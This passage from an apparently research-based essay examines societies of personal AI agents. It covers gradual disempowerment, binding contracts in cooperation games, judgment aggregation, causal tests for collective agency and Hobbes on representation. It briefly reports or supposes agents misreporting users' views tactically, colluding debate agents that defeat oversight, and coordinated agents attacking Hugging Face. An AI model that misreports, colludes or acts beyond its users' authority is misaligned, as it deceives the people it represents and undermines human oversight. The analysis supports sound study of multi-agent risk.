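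In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI might govern better and even give them more effective control over their situation. If so, a society could act on its people's values even if they made few of its decisions.

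### If everyone had a loyal agent

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates as one remedy. These delegates would represent people accurately and keep up with competition that people can't. Giving everyone a delegate would strengthen deliberate control. An agent could read every bill before parliament, organise a boycott within minutes, or tell its user that a popular policy would leave her worse off.

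Faithful agents would not make people economically useful again. If a company can get accounting done for pennies, an accountant's agent can't persuade it to pay her a living wage. The agent could invest her savings if she has any, but if she lives on wages, it would have little to negotiate with, however skilled it was. Personal agents also wouldn't make a government need her taxes again. She would keep her vote, which might be enough to protect her as long as the government respected elections.

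Whether trouble would still spread depends on how well the agents coordinate. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the original paper says that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve important collective problems. He isn't certain, because he thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might race to make threats they can't take back, or the weaker states might reject any deal for fear of losing power later.

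His other example is a population of monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them. But other people and companies work only for their own growth, and they create wealth faster than the representatives can. Over the years, the monkeys and their representatives lose influence. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell the forest, and rent uses up their money.

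The monkeys lose because some of the humans don't represent any monkey. If every capable agent worked for some person, the wealth would at least go to people, though perhaps to very few of them. The analogy fits better if companies and states have powerful agents that serve the institution, which could happen even if every person had a loyal agent.

Another commenter there expects loyal AI to solve the problem. The commenter compares an AI that accepts correction and acts purely as part of its user to a prosthetic leg, and an independent agent to someone who carries the user around. The loyal AI would in effect make the user herself more capable, which would remove her disadvantage in speed and knowledge. But the two insurers would still be in their trap even if they were much smarter. The commenter also concedes that such AI is still only a concept.

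*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) offers some experimental evidence on people who have no agent. In its simulated grid worlds, an assistant serves one user while a bystander moves around the same space. Helping the user sometimes reduced the bystander's ability to affect what happened next. How often it did so varied dramatically with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, which suggests that a better objective could protect bystanders without making the assistant useless. Grid worlds are very simple, but the result shows that one person's faithful agent can reduce another person's influence without anyone intending it.

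A loyal agent may also change its user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If people in such teams worked much faster than they would unaided, but their work reflected their values less well, unaided people would lose work to them. What society produces would then reflect its members' values less well, even with a person on every team. This argument, too, has not been tested.

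### Whether competition can create values

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued against Alexander's fear that competition among many AIs that copy themselves would strip away every value that doesn't help them grow. He pointed out that plankton have competed fiercely in much the same water for ages, and the result is enormous diversity instead of a single best species. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it.

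He argued that human values also came from competition. Groups whose members cooperate can beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Cooperation needs protection from cheats, and he thinks anger evolved partly to punish them. Societies then turned these drives into teachable ideas such as honour, duty and justice. Many animals show similar drives, so a society of competing AIs might develop recognisable values too.

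Millidge listed conditions for this. No agent can be powerful enough to ignore all the others. Agents must be able to gain from trade, communicate with one another, and remember who cheated them. It must also be impractical for them to calculate the best move every time, because he sees rules such as "don't steal" as shortcuts for agents with limited time to think.

Millidge himself raised several ways AIs might not meet these conditions. A very capable AI could work out case by case whether cheating would benefit it. AIs that could read one another's minds might not need trust, and two AIs that wanted different things might merge instead of learning to get along.

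His critics replied that cooperation among machines need not include people. One commenter on the published transcript compared the machines to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. That makes corporations useful, but the commenter doesn't care about them for their own sake and thinks a world containing nothing else would be dead. Another suggested that many AIs could coordinate so well that people would see them as a single agent, as a wild animal might see the humans defending a town against it. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species despite being kind to one another.

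Another objection, from one critic, is that valuing a friend for her own sake is different from being friendly because it is useful. People drop a useful habit as soon as it stops working or they find a better one, as he did when someone showed him a better kind of appointment calendar. An AI that is friendly only because friendliness is useful could drop its friends just as easily.

Millidge largely accepted these points, answering that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation might be a common outcome without involving humans or matching what we think of as good. His argument therefore supports the inheritance claim much less than it first appears to. It gives a reason to expect some kind of order among competing AIs, but people would still need something to offer those AIs, or agents among them that cared about people.

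### Agreements that agents can't break

The two insurers would escape their trap if their agents could make a binding deal. Suppose they sign a contract under which any company that drops review alone pays the other 1.5. A company that drops review while its rival keeps it now gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping it. If its rival drops review, the company gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 by keeping it, more than the 2 it would get by dropping it too. The same faithful agents now advise both owners to keep review, and each owner gets 3.

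In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. Without any help, the models consistently chose the selfish option. The researchers then tried four ways of making cooperation worthwhile, including contracts like the insurers' and a mediator that announces its whole plan beforehand. For instance, the owners could let a mediator decide for them, knowing it would keep review if both joined and drop it for an owner who joined alone. If both join, each gets 3, while an owner who stays out gets at most 2.

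The other two methods relied on consequences in later rounds. When the same players meet repeatedly, an owner who breaks an understanding gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round if her rival then stops cooperating for good. She does at least as well by keeping it if she expects at least one more round on average. When partners change, players need records of how others have behaved.

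Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play lost much of its effect when the models faced different partners, so it may do little for a society where strangers' agents deal with each other only once. But when Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition in which the models that earned more became more common, cooperation under the four methods increased. Selection favoured cooperation once the rules rewarded it, which partly supports Millidge. The models mostly explained their decisions by self-interest, which is closer to what his critics described.

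The findings also bear on whether smarter agents find collective problems easier. Earlier studies that Tewolde and colleagues cite found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in such games. Greater ability may therefore make outcomes worse under bad rules and better under good ones.

In these experiments, software carried out every contract and mediator's plan. Real insurers would need someone to check that review takes place, since an employee who approves a thousand claims an hour can't be reviewing them properly. They would also need a court, or money held in escrow, to make an unwilling company pay. Each agent would need the authority to commit its user, and the user must not be able to cancel the deal once breaking it becomes profitable. The deal would also have to bind newcomers, or a third insurer could drop review and take customers from both. This is consistent with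 the layoff model, where a pact collapses because nothing outside it makes firms comply.

A government could meet most of these requirements by making review compulsory, and Krier's bargaining scheme relies on the state to enforce contracts. Enforcement is much harder between states because they have no authority above them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI may fail unless most countries adopt them, because countries that limit AI could lose economic power to the rest.

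Binding deals also protect only the interests of those who make them. The insurers could use the same kind of contract to agree to reject more claims and penalize any company that approved too many. Their agents would escape the prisoner's dilemma, but the deal would harm the policyholders, who would need their own agents in the negotiation or a law against such deals.

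## Three judges and one verdict: whether a group can have goals of its own

The two insurers' agents produced a result that neither owner wanted, but nobody would say that the two companies together wanted it. Some groups do seem to want things, though. People say that a court takes a certain view of a contract, or that a company wants its rival's customers. A group agent is a group that has beliefs and goals of its own and acts on them. If a society of personal agents became a group agent, it could pursue something that none of its users wanted, even while every agent stayed loyal to its own user.

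### A court that contradicts itself

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if the contract was valid and he broke it. Judge Ames thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Judge Byrne thinks he did something the contract prohibited, but that the contract was never valid. Judge Cole thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

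| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | No | No |
| Byrne | No | Yes | No |
| Cole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a court that takes a majority vote on every question finds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, such as a promotions committee or a political party.

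The court can avoid contradicting itself by voting on fewer questions. If the judges vote only on liability, they find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If they vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, they find him liable.

If each judge were equally likely to accept or reject each premise, 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%, would produce the contradiction. It can be much more likely in large groups. If 60% of a million agents accept each of two unrelated premises, only about 36% accept both, so clear majorities accept each premise but reject the conclusion that follows from them.

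Now suppose the law also requires that the breach caused a loss, and each judge rejects a different premise:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Loss? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Byrne | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cole | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A court that votes on each premise separately can hold a defendant liable even though all three judges would let him go. List and Pettit describe the same problem with three employees who own their company. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution, and they will do so if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each premise, but each owner rejects a different one, so none of them wants to give up the rise. If their personal agents reported all these judgments faithfully and the company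 voted on the premises, the owners would lose a pay rise that all three wanted to keep.

Despite this, voting on the premises is sometimes more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose each judge in the first case is right about each premise 80% of the time, with each judgment independent of the others. If the defendant really is liable, the judges will find him liable about 80% of the time if they vote on the premises, but only about 70% of the time if they vote on the conclusion. However, if just one premise is true, they will wrongly find him liable about 9% of the time by voting on the premises and about 7% by voting on the conclusion. A group could therefore have good reason to overrule its members.

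### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider every rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments of the group, and ask for four things:

- The rule works for any combination of members' judgments, provided each member is consistent, takes a position on everything and accepts whatever follows from her own judgments.
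- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that whether the group accepts one depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way each time.
- The group's judgments meet the standard that the members' judgments meet.

No rule does all this for a group of two or more people who must judge two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. The theorem is related to Arrow's, but it applies to connected questions rather than rankings of options.

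The proof is short for three judges. Because the rule treats judges alike and propositions alike, only the number of judges who accept a proposition can matter. In the first case, "valid contract" has two votes, "breach" has two, "liable" has one and "not liable" has two. If two votes are enough, the court accepts both premises and also accepts "not liable", which contradicts them. If two votes aren't enough, the court rejects "not liable", so it has to accept "liable" on one vote while rejecting the premises that liability requires.

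The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one judge in each pair accepting every claim against the defendant and the other rejecting them all. With an even number, the judges may split equally over liability, and the rule must then accept either both "liable" and "not liable" or neither.

List and Pettit describe how groups manage to be consistent in practice. The members' judgments may happen to line up. If the judges can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no, then the judge in the middle agrees with every majority, and the court is as consistent as she is. This resembles the single-peaked preferences that made majority voting work in the town. Ames, Byrne and Cole can't form such a row, because each of them disagrees with the other two on some question and would have to stand at an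 end, and a row has only two ends.

A group can also give someone the authority to settle contradictions, as companies do with their directors. Or it can accept only what a large majority accepts. With k questions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so the members who reject any of them can't make up the whole group, and at least one member accepts them all. The court in the first case has three questions, so it would need more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three judges, and they aren't unanimous on any question. List and Pettit expect groups that wait for such agreement to get very little done.

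The remaining practical method is to settle some propositions first, as the court does when it votes on premises. This works if members agree on which propositions are premises, but no feature distinguishes them. An employee who is surest that she can't afford to lose the pay rise could take that as her premise and conclude that the danger must be tolerable. Whoever chooses the premises can therefore decide the result, much as whoever set the order of votes chose between the park, the housing and the road.

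### What the members' views don't fix

A group that decides one thing at a time runs into the same problem without noticing it. In List and Pettit's example, a party votes by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose a third of its members want both policies and accept the cuts, a third want only the tax cut, and a third want only the defence spending. Two thirds will then vote against the cuts, although the party's earlier decisions require them. The party has to overrule its majority or reverse an earlier decision, so it must reason from what it has already decided, while each member only has to keep her own opinions consistent.

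List and Pettit infer that for a group to be consistent, its attitude on a question may have to depend on more than its members' attitudes on that question. Suppose that in a second court, Byrne agrees with Ames that the contract was valid and that the defendant kept to it. Ames and Byrne still vote against liability and Cole votes for it, as in the first case. But if the courts vote on premises, the first holds the defendant liable and the second doesn't, because only Cole now finds a breach. Someone who knew only what each judge thought about liability couldn't work out what the court would decide.

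Someone who knew the procedure and the judges' views on every question could work out the group's verdict. The group still supervenes on its members, which means that its attitudes can't change unless something about the members changes. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit say this supervenience must be "set-wise" rather than "proposition-wise", because the group's view on one question depends on the members' views on many. They think this is enough to keep group agency from being mysterious, since it requires no group mind separate from the members.

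### The reply that this is only a way of speaking

An individualist accepts all of this but sees only three judges, a rule and a piece of paper, and doesn't count the court as a further believer. Saying that the court believes the contract was valid is short for saying that the judges voted and the rule gave that answer. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton took this view of groups in general. He thought that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them.

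Quinton's translation fails for the court with three premises. "The court holds him liable" can't mean that most of the judges hold him liable, because none of them does. But an individualist can fix this with a longer translation that mentions the procedure.

She can also argue that talk of group beliefs hides what is going on. Suppose Ames, in the first case, cares more about the verdict than about the reasons for it. An honest vote on the premises would make the defendant liable, so Ames votes that the contract was invalid, although she thinks it was valid, and he is found not liable. Anyone who treats the court as a thinker will wonder how it became convinced that the contract was invalid, when in fact one judge voted tactically. Agents that vote on behalf of their users might do this routinely, since a loyal agent can have a reason to misreport.

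A defender of group agency can answer that outsiders rarely know the votes. A lawyer predicting next year's rulings will do better by relying on the court's published findings, which the court treats as binding, than by guessing the private opinions of judges who may have retired by then. That seems right, but it makes whether a group has goals depend on whether someone finds it useful to say so, and a person who knew more about the members might not need to.

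Who wins this argument matters less to the inheritance claim than it might seem, because both sides agree that a court can take faithful reports from three judges and return a verdict that all three reject. That verdict is no closer to what the judges wanted if we call it the court's own belief rather than merely the output of its procedure.

### Tests for when a group has goals

List and Pettit propose a functional test, based on what a group's internal states do. As Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, a group passes if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share any belief or desire. A court that votes on premises plausibly passes, because its findings represent the facts, its duty to apply the law motivates it, and its procedure connects the two. A court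 that votes on every question separately also has findings, but nothing stops them from contradicting one another.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a test that does not depend on a thing's inner workings. We can predict its behaviour from physical laws, from what it is designed to do, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett calls the third approach the intentional stance. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit applies it to groups by asking whether it helps to model the collective as an agent. He wrote the piece as a conversation with the AI model Claude, which suggested some examples that he accepted. An ant colony is easier to predict as something that wants to survive and protect its queen than ant by ant, but treating a random crowd as a single agent does not make it easier to predict. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of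 why the two cases differ.

Prediction alone is also too easy a test, because the behavior of a group that always does the same thing fits many goals, including the goal of doing that thing. Jørgensen and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and the Cooperative AI Foundation therefore ask how the group would behave if circumstances changed.

Their models contain two kinds of variable. Some record what happens, such as the route a truck takes. Others, called mechanisms, are the rules behind those events, such as the policy by which the truck's agent picks routes. A decision-maker is an agent with utility function U if its policy is rational by the standard of U whatever the other mechanisms are. On the notion of rationality they mainly use, this means that for every setting c of the other mechanisms, it adopts a policy π that maximises

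E[U | π, c]

By this definition anything is an agent, since even a stone maximises a utility function that values all outcomes equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

To apply this to a group, one draws a simpler model with a single decision-maker in place of several. The simpler model is valid if it gives the right answer about every change it can describe:

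P_detailed(τ(V) | y) = P_simple(V* | ω(y))

Here y is a change to some of the mechanisms in the detailed model, and ω translates that change into the simpler model's terms. V and V* are what happens in the detailed and simpler models, respectively, and τ translates V into the simpler model's terms. For the simpler model to be valid, changing the details and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the change and then running the simpler model. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model is valid and its one decision-maker is an agent.

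Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common type of learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor picks actions, and its goal is a high score from the critic. The critic's goal is for its scores to predict the reward that follows. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal. Suppose one action brings an average reward of 0.3 and another 0.6. The critic learns to give those scores, and the actor picks the second action. If the first action's average reward then rises to 0.9, the critic revises its scores and the actor switches. A single agent whose goal was the reward would have made the same choice both times, and the researchers prove that this holds however the rewards and the effects of the actions change. The pair therefore has the reward as its goal.

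They also show that the group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member would keep the same policy whatever happened to the other mechanisms. This result depends on a technical assumption about how the simpler model describes the situation.

Unlike the functional test, this one doesn't require guessing what counts as a group's belief, and it can be proved wrong. But it measures only behaviour, and Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that behaviour is all there is to agency. A group whose members all carry out one person's orders would pass easily. The functional test is more likely to distinguish such a group from one whose goals nobody dictated, because it depends on how the group forms its attitudes.

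### Whether every member can gain by joining

A group may pass these tests and still be bad for the agents inside it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when a composite agent can leave all its members better off. They mainly study parts of a single neural network, but the mathematics applies to any set of agents.

They describe an agent as a set of probabilities Pᵢ(o) over outcomes o, giving more probability to what it prefers. Its utility for an outcome is log Pᵢ(o). The composite multiplies the members' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight βᵢ, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

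P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

A member gains if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own probabilities. With only two possible outcomes, two members who differ can't both gain. Suppose Mira's and Tom's agents are planning a joint holiday on the coast or in the mountains, and Tom's agent gives the coast a higher probability than Mira's does. The composite's probability for the coast lies between theirs. Because it is higher than Mira's agent's probability, her agent gains only if it put the coast above 50%. Because it is lower than Tom's agent's, his agent gains only if it put the coast below 50%. Both can't be true, since Tom's agent put the coast higher than Mira's did.

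With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Here is a case with equal weights:

| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's agent | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Tom's agent | 79.9% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Composite | 96.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.51 to −0.36. Multiplying the probabilities nearly eliminates the options either agent strongly dislikes and shifts their probability to the coast. Averaging the probabilities instead would lower both agents to −1.04. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Averaging amounts to picking a member at random and doing what that member wants, which can be very bad for everyone else.

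The result is more modest than it sounds, because it compares the composite with an agent that acts on its own probabilities and so picks its second choice a fifth of the time. If Mira's agent always chose the coast, it would score −0.22 without Tom's. The gain in this example comes from choosing more consistently, which an agent might manage alone. The theorem shows that a composite needn't sacrifice any of its members, but not that composites of real agents usually benefit them.

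Gains may not reach every level either, because an agent can itself have parts. Lee, Kondor and Ngo point out that a person may fit well into a productive group while her desire to sleep is poorly served.

Ngo pursues the same question in a wider programme he calls coalitional agency, which treats every agent as a coalition of smaller ones that both cooperate and compete. He finds Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities a poor model of a coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. Maximising a weighted sum gives all the cake to one of them unless the weights are exactly balanced, in which case every split scores the same. No choice of weights lets them agree to be fair. Ngo thinks they would do better to commit to a procedure that each does best by following honestly, such as one cutting the cake and the other choosing. He imagines larger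 coalitions that form beliefs through betting markets, choose plans by auction and settle values by voting. One could then infer a coalition's beliefs from its market prices and its goals from its votes. This is still a sketch, and the procedures may not fit together as he hopes.

Kulveit's hierarchical agency programme starts from the relation between a larger agent and the smaller agents within it. He wants mathematics that describes a company and its employees as the same kind of object, each with beliefs and goals, including goals about the other level. A company might want its staff to be more loyal, or might gain power at their expense. He also wants to define what it means for a larger agent to be kind to those within it. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when soldiers and gamblers knew many of the patterns but nobody had a common theory. So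 far he has listed requirements for the theory but has not developed it.

A reader of Kulveit's post offered a toy test for collective intent, in which two players can each have a purpose while the pair has none. Each player chooses heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Tossing makes sense for a player who fears that the other will predict a definite choice and exploit it. But no goal for the pair could make two tosses their single best option, because some definite combination of heads and tails would always serve that goal at least as well.

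### A market, an assembly and a team of agents

The tests disagree most about markets. In the simplest form of Krier's bargaining, the outcome is always the one worth most in total. The factory pollutes if it gains 100 and its neighbour loses 60, but the air becomes clean if her loss rises to 120. A single planner who wanted the greatest total would respond in the same way to any change in these two numbers, so by the causal test this market is an agent, with a goal that neither the neighbour nor the factory has. The market doesn't match a single planner in the case of the resident whose outcome depended on who held the right, because the planner would need a different goal for each owner.

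By the functional test, even the simple market looks doubtful. Its prices might pass for beliefs, but nothing in it aims for the total and works out how to reach it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give another reason to distinguish the market from its members. An agent in a market pursues its own objective and can ignore or undermine the market's purpose, which makes the market a society rather than what they call a hive-mind. They also think that trading programs that follow fixed strategies form a society of the firms that own them, not of the programs. By that reasoning, the less personal agents decide for themselves, the more clearly a market of them is a society of their users.

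Whether an assembly has goals depends on its voting rule. With the majority cycle over the park, the housing and the road, it has no stable goal at all. Jørgensen and colleagues measured how much the rule matters in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens, each of whom weighed the benefits of polluting against the harm from the world's total pollution. Each country set its pollution by a vote. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model that treated every country as one agent could predict the new levels:

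| How each country decides | Error when countries are agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents worked very well for the first two rules but was worse than useless for the third, because a country that lets a random citizen decide has no steady preferences to discover. The town could have removed every reason to lie by drawing one ballot at random, but then it might not have behaved like an agent at all. Some people would welcome this, since a town without goals of its own can't turn them against its residents. However, the simulation was a proof of concept, and it made the task easier by giving every citizen preferences of the same mathematical form and using that form in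 the model of the country.

A team whose agents plan, write and review code for one client looks like the clearest group agent of the three. Lee, Bu and colleagues say that its members have roles but no objectives of their own, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the team. But a common objective isn't enough to pass the causal test. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both pick option A, 2 if both pick option B and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick B. Two agents that each respond to the other's choice can settle on A, because neither gains by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair does count as one agent if each member chooses assuming that its partner will adapt.

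Krishnan's simulated service firm had a different defect. It had a record and a purpose but could not connect them, since decisive evidence changed none of its reports. The 50 agents that a stubborn minority won over in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment are even further from being a group agent. Their failure to switch back is easier to explain by each agent copying the majority than by a group goal.

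### Goals that nobody gave the group

These cases make it less likely that a society of personal agents would become a single agent just by being large. Its members would have separate users and often opposed aims. It would more likely acquire goals through a procedure that someone built to make it consistent, such as a court's vote on premises, or through its parts learning to respond to one another, as the actor and critic do.

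The second route worries researchers more because it could happen without anyone intending it. Lewis Hammond, a co-author of the causal account, also led the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Jørgensen and colleagues cite it for the possibility that several simple systems might accidentally form a collective agent with abilities and objectives that none of them has. The actor and critic show that a group's objective can differ from its members' objectives, but engineers designed that pair to pursue the reward. Nobody has yet shown this happening by accident among agents with different users.

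*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats large groups of agents as a source of ability and lists them among four routes to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. The paper estimates that if effective computing power grows over the next decade as it did over the past one, then for every copy of an AI that can run today, there could be more copies than there are human beings. A group can have great ability without a common goal, as the market does, but a group with both would be much harder to stop. The OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 show that many agents can act together in ways their developer didn't intend. However, those agents had no separate users, so they are weak evidence about a society of personal agents.

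Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their test on arrangements that depend on agents not becoming a single agent. In AI safety by debate, two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, and the method may fail if they collude. A borrower whose agent argues with her bank's agent relies on the same opposition. If the two agents came to share an aim, such as closing the deal quickly, she would find it hard to tell from the transcript, because each might still sound like a loyal advocate. Applying the causal test would mean changing what she wants and checking whether the deal changes too.

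## The state and the company: when a collective's acts are ours

A court that votes on each premise separately can hold a defendant liable even when all three judges would let him go. The verdict is still theirs in an ordinary sense, because they heard the case, cast the votes and signed the result. It is harder to say what users have done when thousands of their personal agents trade overnight and produce a result no user wanted. People have asked the same question about states and companies for centuries. A citizen who voted against a war may still say "we invaded", and her taxes help pay for it, whereas someone who has kept her savings in the same bank for forty years doesn't say "we" about the bank's loans.

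### Machines with human parts

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023), a professor of politics at Cambridge, describes states and companies, such as Britain and BP, as artificial agents that people built and that have far more power than any person. He considers the objection that states and companies consist of people and so are only an extension of us. He replies that modern states and companies keep working whoever staffs them, and that people can copy their design from one country to another. He writes that if war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world, states and companies will have done it rather than us.

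Runciman is careful not to overstate how much states and companies resemble AI. He starts from *Leviathan*, in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man. Runciman decides that the state isn't really a robot, because nobody can see or touch it. It isn't exactly an AI either, because Hobbes never credited it with any intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members, and he wanted a state that would still work with a fool in charge. But the state can act on a scale that no person can. According to a review quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman also compares the state to a general AI, because it serves many purposes, and the company to a narrow AI, because it serves only a few.

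Another limit on the comparison matters more for the inheritance claim. A state is run by people, and an official can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Runciman warns that thinking machines may free states and companies from their dependence on people, and Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A state's acts should therefore be easier to call ours than those of a society of software agents. If the people in a state don't make its acts ours, human training data can hardly do so for the agents.

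A collective can be made of humans without its acts being theirs. Runciman mentions the teams of slaves who built the Egyptian pyramids, who did the work but had no say in whether to build them. A team of architects, on the other hand, can decide on a stadium together without lifting anything. Hobbes's state is also made of people, but they join it willingly, and any claim that they own its acts has to rest on that choice.

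Likewise, the human origin of a model's training data doesn't determine who is acting when a collective acts. Evans and colleagues reasonably call a model's parameters a residue of human communication. But a ransom note made from newspaper headlines consists entirely of journalists' words, and the demand still comes from the person who assembled it. The data's human origin may explain why a model has learned something about what people value, so it bears on whether a collective's conduct would reflect those values.

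### What a user authorises

Hobbes (1651), in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, explains how one person's act can belong to another. He calls the representative the "actor" and the person who owns the act the "author". Authority is the right to act that the author has given the actor. An agreement the actor makes within that authority binds the author as if she had made it herself, but an agreement outside it does not bind her. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the actor's authority does so at their own risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

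Most of this fits personal agents surprisingly well. A user who tells her agent to spend up to $60 on a bicycle owes the seller $55 if the agent agrees to that price, but on Hobbes's rule she doesn't owe $90 if it agrees to $90. Hobbes would then hold the actor, here the agent, to the deal, but software has no money and can't go to court. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent to a legal owner, which would give the seller someone to sue but would make the owner answer for more than she authorised.

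Hobbes also argues that a crowd can act as one when a single representative acts for all its members with the consent of each. The unity comes from the representative, since the members remain many separate authors. Each member owns everything he does if they gave him unlimited authority, and otherwise only what she commissioned.

Suppose ten million people accept a provider's terms, which allow their agents to buy, sell and negotiate. Over a year of separate deals, the agents settle into a convention that the tenant pays whenever a booking falls through. Each user authorised her own agent's deals, but nobody authorised the convention, which appears in no one's instructions. For the convention to be theirs in Hobbes's sense, the users would need a common representative, but each is represented by a separate agent.

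Accepting the same terms and using agents that run on the same model doesn't make the provider the users' common representative, just as a bank's savers haven't appointed the bank to govern them. A clause making users responsible for whatever results might settle who pays for a loss, if a court upheld it, but nobody would have decided on the convention. Tenants who use another provider, or no agent, wouldn't have accepted these terms.

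People can therefore author an outcome without wanting it, or want one without authoring it. The three employees who own their company and vote on premises all wanted to keep their pay rise, but they lose it by their own authority because they agreed to the procedure. Each of the two insurers authorised her agent to drop human review, but neither authorised the situation in which both had dropped it.

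### Standing for someone and acting for her

A representative can have authority and still do the job badly. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin made this point in 1967, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four views of representation she distinguished. The formalistic view concerns only how representatives got their position and whether people can punish them for what they do with it. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people represented, as a jury might match its town in age and income. The symbolic view concerns what the representative means to them, as a king may embody a country for people who have never met him. The substantive view concerns what representatives do for people.

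Resembling or symbolizing someone is a way of standing for them, while substantive representation means acting for them. A lawyer can act for a client without resembling him. An agent on Moltbook that used capital letters as often as its owner stood for him a little better than a random agent would have, but it might still have acted against his interests, for example by selling his bicycle for half its value.

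A dinner in New York in 2026 shows how easily representing people can be confused with being them. Twenty-two technology founders and investors ate at a restaurant while 14 of their agents held a party in an online chatroom, according to a New York Times story in The Indian Express. Dorothy Chang, the venture capitalist who organised it, limited the agents' chat to 30 minutes, banned links, and allowed agents to share only what their users had permitted. "They are not us and shouldn't pretend to be us," she said. She saw the agents as representatives, almost like a publicist or a talent agent, rather than clones.

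This is a claim about acting for people. But when Chang read parts of the chat aloud, the guests could judge only whether their agents resembled them, by saying the sort of thing they would have said. They mostly agreed with their agents' positions. One agent challenged the others to name a decision they could make together without their humans, and called the discussion "protocol theater" if nobody could. One guest enjoyed the exchange but said the agents hadn't achieved anything. Because nothing was at stake, the dinner couldn't test whether Chang's description was right, though it seems the right thing to want from an agent.

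Acting for someone also raises an old dispute about whether representatives should follow instructions, as delegates, or their own judgement, as trustees. Pitkin thought that representation involved both demands and that theorists shouldn't try to remove the tension between them. A representative has to be free to depart from what people want, and those people have to be free to object. She suggested judging representatives by the reasons they give for departing. It would be sensible to require such reasons from a personal agent, which may often have more information about a deal than its user. But this would demand a lot of users, since someone with dozens of transactions a day is unlikely to read the reasons.

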